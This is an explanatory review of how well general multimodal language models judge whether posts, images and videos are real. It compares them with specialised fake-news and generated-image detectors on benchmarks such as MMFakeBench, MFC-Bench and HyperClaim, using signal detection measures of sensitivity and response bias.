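# Can general multimodal language models judge whether content is true?

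## What would it mean for a model to judge whether content is true?

A multimodal language model is a general-purpose language model that takes in images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-VL family. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and, increasingly, check whether a picture or a post is real. Developers also build or train specialised detectors to catch false stories, edited photographs or generated video. We can ask how well general models perform compared with these detectors, and whether they answer "real" too often. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't separate the two.

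A real post shows what the task involves. On 28 October 2022, as Typhoon Paeng neared the Philippines, Facebook users began sharing a photograph of houses and buildings deep in floodwater. The words "Cotabato City" ran across the middle, and the captions asked for help for the city. The photograph was genuine but showed Brisbane. In *Photo shows Australia flood, NOT Cotabato during Paeng* (2022), VERA Files traced it to an Australian user's post from February of that year using reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online.

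"Is this real?" can be a question about authenticity, veracity or consistency. An image is authentic if it is an unaltered capture of a real scene, as this one was apart from the added lettering. Veracity is whether what the post asserts about the world is true, and here it was not. Consistency is whether the text and picture agree, which depends on how closely one looks. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fake-news detection with these models, describes a common way to score it. Software turns the caption and the picture into lists of numbers in a shared space, and the inconsistency is one minus their similarity. A flood caption over a flood photograph would presumably score as consistent. The survey also lists intent to manipulate separately from factuality, which seems right, since some of the people who shared the Brisbane picture may have been trying to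 help.

### Where the falsehood sits

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, a test set of 11,000 image-text pairs, sort misleading posts by the source of the falsehood:

- **False text.** A rumour comes with a picture that appears to support it.
- **Generated or altered image.** The text is accurate, and the picture shows something that did not happen.
- **Out-of-context image.** Text and image are each sound, and the pairing is false. (The benchmark's own category is a little wider: it includes pairs that no longer agree because someone edited a word or an object.)

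Nicholas (2026), in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, describes three misleading posts that appeared within about a day of the flash floods that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026. The first showed a before-and-after image of a ruined town, and an invisible watermark confirmed that it came from an OpenAI image generator. The second used a 2021 clip of a landslide in Atami, Japan, played in reverse. The third paired genuine footage of the Nepal disaster with the claim that HAARP, a research facility in Alaska, had caused it. Each post requires a different kind of check. The generated image may contain visual flaws or a watermark. Identifying the Atami clip requires knowing or finding out where the footage first appeared, and judging the HAARP claim requires some knowledge of what can cause a flood.

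Sometimes a post contains almost no evidence of whether it is true. In August 2026, two copies of a ten-second video of a flooded street, captioned as the city of Lipa, drew over 10 million views in total. Lipa had flooded that month, but the footage came from Canlaon City, in another province, and dated from the previous November, as VERA Files reported in *Old video PASSED OFF as recent flooding in Batangas* (2026). A landmark can help. The Brazilian flood video behind another false Philippine post, which VERA Files examined in *Photo shows flooding in Brazil, NOT in Bulacan* (2025), shows a well-known football stadium in the water. Without such a clue, a judge that sees only the post can do little better than guess.

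Dividing falsehoods by their source is a simplification. *MMMMM* (2026) proposes a fuller taxonomy and reviews earlier schemes with five, seven and ten categories. One of those categories covers false claims that a genuine image is fabricated. A judge that answers "fake" to everything would make the same error about every genuine image.

Benchmarks also differ in the questions they put to models. *MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has separate yes-or-no questions about whether the content is manipulated, whether the claim matches its image, and whether the claim is true, judging by the image. To answer all three correctly about the Brisbane photograph, a model would have to recognise Brisbane, or at least rule out Cotabato.

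### From picture to verdict

A multimodal model first cuts the image into small patches. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that capture what is in them and how they relate. The model also splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. The language model then combines the image and text vectors by attention, a mechanism that updates each vector with weighted information from the others.

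The model uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ai and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the picture, the prompt and the tokens already written. No part of this procedure is dedicated to checking truth. The model generates "fake" the same way it generates any other token, and when the prompt demands a yes or a no, the verdict is usually the more probable word. That probability can reflect a blurred hand or a recognised street in the picture, but it can also reflect the phrasing of the question or a general tendency to answer yes.

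Developers often train the image encoder on pictures with captions, so that a picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. This rewards agreement between picture and words, which helps a model spot a caption about a hurricane over a video of calm weather. But Ai and colleagues cite work in which even large models of this type got finer points wrong, including negation, spatial relations and which object has which attribute.

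A specialised detector is simpler. It extracts features from the input and passes them to a classifier, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the item is fake. Its developers train it on labelled examples of real and fake items. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 systems on 100 images, classifies an image as fake when this number reaches 0.5. An operator who wants to miss fewer fakes can lower the cut-off. General models can also state a probability if the prompt asks for one, as it did in this benchmark, but they generate that figure as text, like the rest of their answer.

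A detector of generated images would correctly classify the Brisbane photograph as not generated, but it would not detect that the post is false. A general model can at least be asked the question the user cares about, which is whether the post is true.

### Ability and disposition

The case against general models rests on two claims. The first, about ability, is that they separate true content from false less well than systems built for the purpose. The second, about disposition, is that they do worse because they accept inputs as true unless someone adds a checking mechanism. This second claim resembles truth-default theory in psychology, which holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious.

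A model can detect the signs of fakery well and still miss many fakes because it has a strong habit of answering "real". Instructing it to be more suspicious might correct most of these errors. The same instruction would not help a model that cannot tell real from fake, because it would start to call genuine photographs fake along with the actual fakes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) draws the same practical conclusion from language models answering trivia questions: poor discrimination calls for better training data or a better architecture, while a badly placed threshold only needs adjustment.

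A reader cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these is wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different task, in which a model must decide whether a request warrants calling a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reach balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

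Research on people shows that an intervention can change how well they tell two kinds of content apart without changing which answer they favour, or the reverse. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a training session made analysts clearly better at telling generated images from real ones, with no significant change in which answer they favoured. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reanalyses studies of *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against misinformation. It found that in all but two cases the game made players more inclined to reject news without making them better at telling true from false.

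The same ambiguity applies to any "checking mechanism" for models. A checking step might only make the model more likely to answer "fake", or it might provide information the model lacked. Evidence retrieval, which searches outside the model for material relevant to a claim, does the latter when it finds the Brisbane original. The share of fakes caught rises in both cases, so a study that reports only that share doesn't show which one occurred.

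### Measuring them separately

Signal detection theory provides a measure for each. With "fake" as the signal, the hit rate H is the share of fake items that the judge calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real items that it calls fake.

We can assume that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is fake. The amounts for real items form a bell curve, and the amounts for fakes form another that sits higher on the scale but overlaps the first. The judge says "fake" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

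d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1. The judge leans towards "real" if c is positive and towards "fake" if c is negative.

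Suppose two hypothetical judges each assess the same 100 fakes and 100 real items. Judge A flags 60 of the fakes and 10 of the real items. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, its d′ is 1.53 and its c is +0.51. Judge B flags 90 of the fakes and 40 of the real items, which gives the same d′ and a c of −0.51.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes called fake (H) | 60% | 90% |
| Real items called fake (F) | 10% | 40% |
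| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion c | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy if 50% of items are fake | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 70% are fake | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy if 5% are fake | 88.5% | 61.5% |

Judges A and B are equally able throughout, but B looks far better when the test is mostly fakes, and A does when the test is closer to an ordinary photo album.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies these measures to pairs of animal photographs. It equates a d′ of 1 with 69% balanced accuracy, 2 with 84% and 3 with 93%. It also covers the case where a judge flags all or none of the items in a class. The z for that class would then be infinite, so researchers estimate the rate as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), where x is the number of items flagged out of n.

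The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width. Cacioli tested that assumption on three small language models and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, a d′ computed from a single pair of rates changes somewhat with the threshold, so a small difference in d′ between two models with very different leanings is weak evidence that one is better at telling true content from false.

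The sign of a bias score also needs careful interpretation. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 human judgements, also reports discrimination and bias separately, and its positive bias scores likewise mean a tendency to answer "true". But *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* treats true information as the signal, so a "hit" is a true item recognised as true. Some studies don't separate discrimination from bias and report truth bias as the share of items judged true. When most of the items are false, this measure mixes ability with the tendency to answer "true".

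### Scores that reward a constant answer

Many benchmarks report neither d′ nor c, and many contain far more items of one class than of the other. In MMFakeBench, 70% of the pairs are misleading, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 70% accurate. In MFC-Bench, which constant answer scores higher depends on the task. Of the 2,000 veracity items, 1,531 are not factual, so a model that rejected every item would be 77% accurate. Of the 6,000 face-swap items, 4,000 are unmanipulated, so a model that accepted every item would be 67% accurate.

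The F1 score, a popular alternative to accuracy, does not solve this. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake, with recall, which is the same thing as H:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) points out that F1 ignores true negatives, which are the real items correctly labeled "real" when "fake" is the positive class. VendorBench-100 contains 79 fakes and 21 real images, so a judge that always says "fake" has a precision of 0.79, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.88. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, a defect that *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* describes. If "real" is the positive class, the same judge's F1 is zero.

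The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the true labels and the judge's labels. With TP for fakes called fake, TN for real items called real, FP for real items called fake and FN for fakes called real:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and a high value requires good results on both classes. If a judge always gives the same answer, the formula gives 0/0, and Chicco and Jurman use a limit argument to set the value to 0.

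The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In the results of Deshmukh and colleagues the general model GLM-5.2 scores 71% accuracy and an F1 of 0.83, against 49% and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 flagged all 21 real images as fake, while Claude flagged none of them and caught 28 of the 79 fakes. Their MCCs are −0.15 and 0.32. Converting the counts with the correction above gives GLM-5.2 a d′ of about −0.75 and a c of −1.6, and Claude a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of +1.2. (With only 21 real images these are rough figures.)

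MCC still measures verdicts at only one threshold, so it cannot replace d′ and c. The invented judges A and B both have an MCC of 0.52 on the balanced test, but if 70% of the items are fake, A's MCC falls to 0.46 and B's rises to 0.53. Verdict counts also cannot show how well a system's underlying scores ranked the items. On VendorBench-100, the commercial detector TruthScan produced exactly the same counts as Claude, but its ROC-AUC was 92%, compared with 79% for Claude. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake receives a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so 50% is chance. The 0.5 cut-off discarded much of the information in TruthScan's scores.

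### What a lean towards "real" can mean

A model's criterion can vary between tests, so a single result doesn't establish a general trait. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled every real image in VendorBench-100 as real, but *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that it called 68% of real photographs AI-generated. Its lean reversed between the two tests, which used different images and prompts. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from two-way labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so values of c from different tests are not directly comparable.

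A model's answers can also reflect a preference for the word "yes" or "no". In MFC-Bench, "yes" to the manipulation question means fake, while "yes" to the matching or truth question means real. A model biased toward "yes" would therefore call too much content fake on the first question and too much real on the others. Dong and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in their tool-use task by reversing the question, so that "no" became the answer in favour of acting. For four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other twelve remained cautious after the correction.

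A lean towards "real" can be sensible. Most photographs show something that happened, and in the table above the trusting judge does better when fakes are rare. So a positive c on its own is weak evidence that a model takes inputs at face value. The evidence is stronger if the lean persists when the question is reversed, and if it appears on items that the same model can tell apart when questioned further.

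## How do general models compare with specialised detectors on false posts and videos?

Which does better depends mostly on what the detector was trained on. On posts that pair text with a picture, general models from 2023 and 2024 beat off-the-shelf detectors. On short videos, a detector trained on earlier videos from the same collections beat GPT-4o by 17 to 31 percentage points. The newest general model in any of the studies is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. None of the studies tests a frontier model from 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

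### Posts with pictures

Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*, put 1,570 claims about pictures to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, and to three open models. Many of the claims came from the fact-checking site Snopes. The models could not search for anything, so they had only the picture and whatever they had learned in training. On the three public collections in the test, GPT-4V was right 80% to 83.5% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, managed 52% to 68% in its larger version. Its smaller version called 337 of the 400 claims in one balanced collection true and only 6 false. (Most of its other answers did not follow the required format.)

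GPT-4V leaned slightly the other way, answering "false" 195 times and "true" 158 times in the same collection. In several of the errors that Geng and colleagues print, it rejected claims that were odd but true. It rejected a photograph of an octopus with 96 tentacles because octopuses have eight. It also rejected a genuine picture of Notre-Dame burning with the Eiffel Tower right behind it, apparently because it did not account for how a telephoto lens makes distant objects look closer together.

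Without the picture, GPT-4V did worse on all four collections, but the larger LLaVA did better on all four, rising from 52% to 62% on one of them. Geng and colleagues suggest that doctored pictures had misled LLaVA. For example, it could reason from the words alone that Barack Obama was unlikely to promote a presidential run by his wife, but it accepted the claim when also shown a picture of him holding the campaign T-shirt.

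MMFakeBench is a harder test. Liu and colleagues asked each model to choose between four labels: real, false text, false image and mismatched pair. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally, whatever its size. GPT-4V scored 48.8 on the 10,000 test pairs, and 74.2 when the three misleading labels were combined into a single "fake" label. Eight of the nine models with around 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored below 50 on this easier version.

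A program that always answered "fake" would score 41.2 here, and one that always answered "real" would score 23.1. Some of the small models did little else. Because the share of misleading pairs is known to be 70%, the published averages are enough to work out how often each judge was right about each class:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Misleading pairs flagged | Real pairs passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
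| GPT-4V | 74.2 | 76% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 64.3 | 54% | 89% |
| People (80 volunteers) | 54.9 | 55% | 60% |
| VILA-7B | 41.2 | 100% | 0% |
| PandaGPT-7B | 24.1 | 1% | 100% |

VILA put every pair into a misleading category and PandaGPT accepted nearly everything, so small models do not all fail by being too trusting. The two strongest models, GPT-4V and LLaVA-34B, are closer in ability than their scores suggest. Their d′, which measures how well a model separates real from misleading content, is about 1.5 and 1.3 respectively. Their criteria, which measure bias towards one answer, differ much more, at roughly 0 and +0.6. Most of the ten-point gap in macro-F1 therefore seems to come from LLaVA-34B's tendency to answer "real", which a better prompt might correct.

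Liu and colleagues also ran six specialised detectors on the 1,000 pairs of the validation set. The best of them, HAMMER, scored 43.0, hardly more than always answering "fake" would score. That comparison is unfair to the detectors, since each handles only one source of falsehood, so the researchers combined the best text detector, the best image detector and the best mismatch detector into one system. The combined system scored 47.6, compared with 62.9 for LLaVA-34B and 72.3 for GPT-4V with a single plain prompt.

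Liu and colleagues analyse individual failures by GPT-4V and three open models for each source of falsehood. All four models accepted a fluent, plausible rumour written by ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot critically assess such text without retrieving relevant evidence. The models missed a swollen neck or a distorted face in edited photographs of Donald Trump because they focused on his expression and gestures. They also missed mismatches between images and captions when both depicted a person giving a speech, because they did not check further details.

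These are chosen examples, and nobody counted how often each kind of failure occurred. The aggregate scores support the point about images, because GPT-4V caught fewer than half of the edited images and fewer than half of the generated ones. The point about text is harder to interpret, because a fluent rumour with a matching generated picture may contain no sign that it is false. The volunteers did far worse than GPT-4V and were right about real or fake only 57% of the time. Accepting such a post shows that the model lacked information, but not that it would have ignored a reason for doubt.

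GPT-4V's results also varied by task on MFC-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used to test 12 models on 33,000 items. GPT-4V reached an F1 of 75.2 at spotting genuine pictures with the wrong caption, 60.0 at judging whether a claim was true, and 45.6 at spotting manipulation. The manipulations include swapped faces, new backgrounds, and captions that GPT-4 rewrote to express the opposite mood. The tasks have different mixes of real and fake items, so these scores can't be compared precisely.

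One set of results for GPT-4o separates the two classes throughout. Kheddache and Lalonde (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, told the model that it was an expert in multimodal analysis. They had it rate each post from 0 to 9 on source reliability, signs of manipulation and four other questions, the last of them an overall verdict. They tried this on samples from five collections. The last two columns here follow from the rates they report:

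| Collection | Fake items called fake | Real items called real | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact (political news) | 64% | 95% | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 39% | 96% | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| MMFakeBench | 51% | 83% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| AMMEBA (misinformation found online) | 52% | 61% | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | 40% | 20% | −1.1 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o leaned towards "real" on four of the five datasets, and strongly on celebrity news. Its ability to tell real from fake varied just as much, from good on PolitiFact to almost none on AMMEBA, where shifting the threshold would help very little. The Fakeddit row looks wrong. Its score is so far below chance that reversing GPT-4o's answers would give a good result, so a problem with the labels or the scoring seems more likely than a real tendency to answer wrongly. The results also call for caution because the paper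 says that a rating of 5 or more counts as real, although the prompt defines 9 as "highly fake". That is presumably a slip in the write-up, since otherwise GPT-4o would have rated nearly every genuine PolitiFact story as fake.

For two of the collections, Kheddache and Lalonde also tested the model three times on the same 1,000 items. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the verdict changed at least once for 12% of the GossipCop items and 11% of the AMMEBA items. Someone who asks about a post only once would not see this inconsistency. The researchers had set the model to choose its words with some randomness, which probably explains much of the variation.

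### Short videos

Specialised detectors look much stronger than general models on video. *HyperClaim* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector for short news videos and compares it with earlier detectors and general models on three collections. FakeSV contains Chinese videos from Douyin and Kuaishou, and FakeTT contains TikTok videos. The fakes in FakeVV are news videos whose text was changed to name the wrong person, place or other entity.

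HyperClaim is based on the idea that a false video may be plausible except for one name or a few seconds of footage. An encoder first turns the title, up to 16 frames and any other available text, such as a transcript, words on the screen and viewers' comments, into vectors. The system then looks for words that clearly match particular frames, keeps at most 48 of them, and links each to its two best-matching frames. It also links neighbouring frames to each other, and all the words within a comment to each other. It passes information along these links, so that a phrase such as "near Malibu" can affect how it weighs the matching frames. Finally, it compares its summary of the title with its summary of the frames and feeds the result to a classifier.

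The researchers trained it on the older 85% of each collection and tested it on the newest 15%. These are the accuracies for HyperClaim and four of the systems it competed with:

| System | FakeSV | FakeTT | FakeVV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperClaim | 83.7% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| FakingRecipe (an earlier video detector) | 69.5% | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| BERT (a small text model) | 65.4% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
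| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.6% | 59.2% | 54.0% |

The general models worked zero-shot, meaning they received an instruction but no training examples for the task. Even BERT, which reads only text, beat GPT-4o on two of the three collections.

GPT-4o did poorly on FakeVV mainly because it was bad at telling real videos from fake ones. If half the test videos are fake, which fits the published figures, its precision and recall imply a d′ (a measure of how well it separates the two) of about 0.4, compared with about 2.3 for HyperClaim. GPT-4o also gave one of the two answers much too rarely, but changing its decision threshold could not have closed a gap that large.

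This comparison has limits. Wang and colleagues took the general models' scores from the paper on Fact-R1, a model trained to reason about video misinformation, rather than running the models themselves. In that earlier test, models that cannot take video received a written description of it. HyperClaim also had useful text to work from, including viewers' comments, some of which may have said that the video was fake. A version that saw only the text of FakeSV still reached 70%, more than GPT-4o's score.

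General models look much stronger in a second test on FakeSV. Cui, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception, Understanding and Reasoning*, tested eight of them on 753 videos from the collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 77.3% correct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 75.7% of the time, 18 points more than in the HyperClaim table. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4o and HyperClaim on FakeSV. The two studies chose their test videos differently and probably worded their prompts differently too, so the difference between Gemini's 77.3% and HyperClaim's 83.7% is not a reliable measure of the true gap. Still, the HyperClaim table alone makes the general models look much weaker on these videos than they can be.

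Cui and colleagues also tested whether the models reached their verdicts for good reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had drafted lists of the people, logos, places and background facts relevant to each video, and experts had checked and corrected them. The researchers counted how many of these items appeared in each model's explanations. One video supposedly shows a freight train travelling from Yiwu in China to London, but the engines carry the logo of BNSF, a railway that runs only in North America. A good explanation would mention that. Gemini cited 63% of the relevant details in the videos and 47% of the background facts, more than any of the other seven models, but its part in drafting the lists may have given it an advantage. As the researchers report, models that cited more were broadly more accurate. But InternVL3-78B cited only about a quarter of either and was still right 74.5% of the time,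 so much of its success must have come from something else, perhaps the general look and tone of false videos.

Creators often lay their own text over a video. In the same study, Cui and colleagues argue that models treat this text as being as reliable as the original footage, though it is easier to falsify. They give an example but do not measure how often this happens. They did test how well models could identify the text's visual features, and the best scores were 47% for naming its colour and 60% for locating it on the screen.

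*From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general model can catch some types of misleading video far more often than others. Its dataset, WildFakeBench, has about 10,000 short videos from six platforms, including YouTube, Instagram and Weibo. Experts sorted the misleading ones into ten types. GPT-4o caught 94.5% of those made or heavily edited with AI, 84.5% of those with exaggerated narration and 79.3% of those with faulty logic. It caught 66.7% of the videos that splice unrelated events into one story, 58.5% of those with altered text, 32.7% with altered sound and 16.2% with altered footage.

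The average over all ten types is 65.1%, but it appears to leave out the real videos. That would make it an average hit rate rather than an accuracy, so it wouldn't measure how often real videos were labelled fake. GPT-4o might have caught so many AI-generated videos partly because it tended to label videos fake.

The differences between the types are more informative. All ten types are compared with the same real videos, so they share the same false-alarm rate, whatever it was. If the model used roughly one threshold throughout, it must have been far more sensitive to generated videos than to tampered ones. It did better than chance on tampered videos only if it flagged fewer than about 16% of the real ones.

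The set-up partly explains this. GPT-4o received eight frames from each video and no sound, so it could detect an altered soundtrack only by inferring it from the text and pictures. A cut between two clips could also easily fall between two sampled frames. The other models had trouble with altered footage too, and none of those given a direct prompt detected more than 40% of it. The researchers' own system, which divides the work into several steps and can search for evidence, had the best average, 68.6%. It raised the figure for altered sound to 81%, helped by a model that could process audio.

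### Detectors on data they have not seen

HyperClaim was tested on newer videos than it was trained on, but both sets came from the same collections, so they shared platforms, labelling methods and, in FakeVV, the process for making fakes. A newsroom or social network would need a detector that works on fakes from any source.

Liu and colleagues tested HAMMER, a specialised detector trained on DGM4, a collection of news photographs and captions with known kinds of edits. It scored 83.2 on DGM4 but 44.1 on MMFakeBench. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on examples from MMFakeBench. Ten examples made little difference, but a hundred raised its MMFakeBench score to 60.8 and a thousand raised it to 72.4, while its DGM4 score fell to 63.2. FKA-Owl, a detector built on a multimodal model, rose from 44.6 to 76.2 on MMFakeBench and fell from 78.5 to 64.8 on DGM4. A thousand labelled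 examples were therefore enough to bring a specialised detector level with GPT-4V, but it lost much of its earlier ability on DGM4.

Sharma and Patil (2026) ran the largest experiment on this point in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*. They built 225 detectors by combining five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of merging the two and three simple classifiers. They trained each detector separately on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews (news with AI-generated images and text) and VLDBench (articles with pictures), and tested each trained version on its own collection and the two it had not seen. Including tests with the text or the image removed, they ran 3,375 experiments.

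The detectors did worse whenever they were tested on a collection they had not been trained on. Macro-precision, the main measure, is the average of the precision for each class, and it fell by between 8 and 36 points. The smallest drop was on VLDBench, where even detectors trained for it were only 64% accurate on average, so their scores had less room to fall. The worst case was training on VLDBench and testing on MiRAGeNews, where ROC-AUC dropped from about 95% to 53%. Chance is 50%, so changing the detectors' cut-off would not have solved the problem.

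The detectors had probably learned patterns specific to each collection. When Sharma and Patil removed the images, macro-precision fell by 13 points on average, compared with 5 points when they removed the text. On MiRAGeNews, it fell by 22 points without the images. A detector that recognises traces of certain image generators has little evidence to use when the fakes are ordinary photographs with false captions.

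Sharma and Patil say in their abstract that they will show when design choices "fail silently", but they never define or measure silent failure. Their results do make the danger plausible. A classifier returns a label and a probability for anything it receives, including a kind of post on which it is guessing. Testing whether the failure is silent would require checking whether the stated probabilities drop along with the accuracy. Sharma and Patil leave calibration, the match between stated probabilities and accuracy, to future work.

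Sharma and Patil did not test any general models, but MMFakeBench allows a rough comparison. GPT-4V, without training for the task, was 76% accurate on its test set. The best of the simple classifiers trained on 8,800 pairs from the benchmark reached about 78%, though the test items were not identical. The same kinds of classifier averaged only 55% on MMFakeBench after training on MiRAGeNews and 49% after training on VLDBench. Sharma and Patil kept their encoders fixed, so a more elaborate detector such as HyperClaim might well lose less accuracy on unfamiliar collections, but all three of HyperClaim's scores come from collections it had trained on. This evidence favours a specialised detector when labelled examples of the expected fakes are available, and suggests a general model is the safer choice otherwise.

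### Labels, artificial fakes and remembered events

All of these scores depend on the labels being right and on "fake" meaning the same thing in every dataset. Fakeddit's "manipulated" pictures, for example, come from a Reddit forum where people edit photographs as a contest, and many of the edits are only decorative. When Liu and colleagues wanted misinformation from this source, they had volunteers pick out 550 suitable pictures from 7,693. If the original labels are kept, a model that recognises an obvious joke and doesn't call it disinformation is marked wrong. WildFakeBench has a similar problem because two of its categories, exaggerated narration and offensive content, can include videos that contain no false claims.

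Some labels in collections of out-of-context images are doubtful for another reason. Liu and colleagues include pairs in which the person named in the caption does appear in the picture, but at a different event. Newspapers often illustrate a story about a politician with an older portrait, and a sensible reader wouldn't call that a falsehood. Labelling errors and doubtful cases like these limit the score of a model that judges each item on its merits. They lower a trained detector's score less, because it can learn a collection's labelling patterns as well as its facts.

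Artificial fakes favour trained detectors in the same way. In MMFakeBench, some false texts are altered sentences from Wikipedia, while the real texts come from photo captions, newspapers and Reddit. A classifier could raise its score by learning to label encyclopaedia-style sentences as fake. The false texts are also shorter, averaging 12.6 words against 15.8 for the real ones. The HyperClaim paper acknowledges that FakeVV's swapped names suit its system particularly well, because the system looks for small conflicts between words and frames. It also notes that HyperClaim leads on FakeSV and FakeTT. Those two scores are a better guide to the system's value because the fakes in both datasets come from real platforms.

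General models have an unfair advantage of their own. PolitiFact and Snopes publish their verdicts, and a model trained on them can repeat a verdict without judging the content. GPT-4o's best result in the table above was on PolitiFact. Geng and colleagues looked for traces of this by counting explanations that contained phrases such as "been debunked". GPT-4V used them more than any other model on the three public collections. It was right in 86.5% of those cases and in 84.4% of the others, so recall that was visible in the explanations made little difference to accuracy, though a model can also repeat a remembered verdict without using such phrases.

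They also collected 186 claims from Snopes articles that appeared after GPT-4V's release in September 2023. The model's accuracy on these was 73.7%, about 8 points below its average on the older claims. The sample is small, with a margin of error of around 6 points either way, but some of the drop is probably real. Part of the drop came from claims that the model did not label either true or false. When it did choose one of those labels, it was right 79.6% of the time. Some claims in new articles may still be about old content. One of the 186 concerns the famous 1969 photograph of the software engineer Margaret Hamilton beside a stack of code as tall as she is, which had been on the web for years.

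This problem grows as models get newer. The videos in FakeSV date from 2017 to 2022 and those in FakeTT from 2019 to 2024. A model trained in 2026 could have been trained on fact-checks of many of them, so a high score on either collection would be hard to interpret. A fair test would need posts about events after the model's training data ends, and a detector that had not been trained on material from the same source as those posts.

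## Can general models tell generated or altered images and videos from real ones?

The best general models are now good at telling fake portraits from real ones, but they are still bad at doing the same for realistic video. In a test published in August 2026, two of them separated real portraits from generated ones better than adults in their twenties did. In another test from the same month, the best general model was right 63% of the time on videos of disasters, wars and other crises, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A few commercial detectors are much better than general models on varied images, but most free detectors do worse than a typical general model. These tests measure only whether models can recognize authentic images and videos, not whether they can tell if a caption is true.

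### What gives a fake away

Forensic detectors mostly look for traces that people can't see. Many generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to make a picture. Each enlargement fills in the missing values by a fixed rule, which leaves a faint, regular pattern. A detector can expose this pattern with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The pattern appears as unusual peaks at some of those frequencies.

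Deshmukh and colleagues also describe detectors that learn a generator's statistical "fingerprint" from examples, and reconstruction detectors, which have an image generator encode a picture and recreate it from that encoding. The generator usually copies generated pictures more closely than photographs, so a small difference between the picture and its copy suggests a fake.

Altered photographs leave different evidence from fully generated images. A face swap changes only the face, so the rest of the picture still has the statistics of a genuine photograph, and the best clue may be the seam where the new face meets the old skin. One avatar tool leaves a faint glowing outline around the person, which a detector of frequency patterns would miss. If an edit covers only a small patch, a detector that gives the whole picture one score may dilute the evidence so much that the picture passes as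 genuine. Shrinking or compressing a picture also destroys much of the fine detail that these detection methods need.

General models tend to explain their verdicts by citing things a person could see. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, asked six models to judge portraits and explain their answers. GPT-5.2, the most accurate, cited oddly shaped objects, unnatural textures and blurred backgrounds. One generated portrait fooled four of the models every time, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 caught it, citing inconsistent blurring in the hair and an implausible background. Antipov (2026), in *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя* ("The detector said 'not AI'. Why you can't trust it"), writes that checking the best-known clues (fingers, teeth and garbled lettering) is becoming pointless.

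These explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. One of the Kent researchers checked the explanations for ten images by hand and found no invented details. But *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which collected 3,738 explanations, found that the cues they cited matched the model's verdict rather than whether the picture was real. Both findings can be right, because a blurred background may really be there but doesn't prove that a portrait is fake, since many genuine portraits have one.

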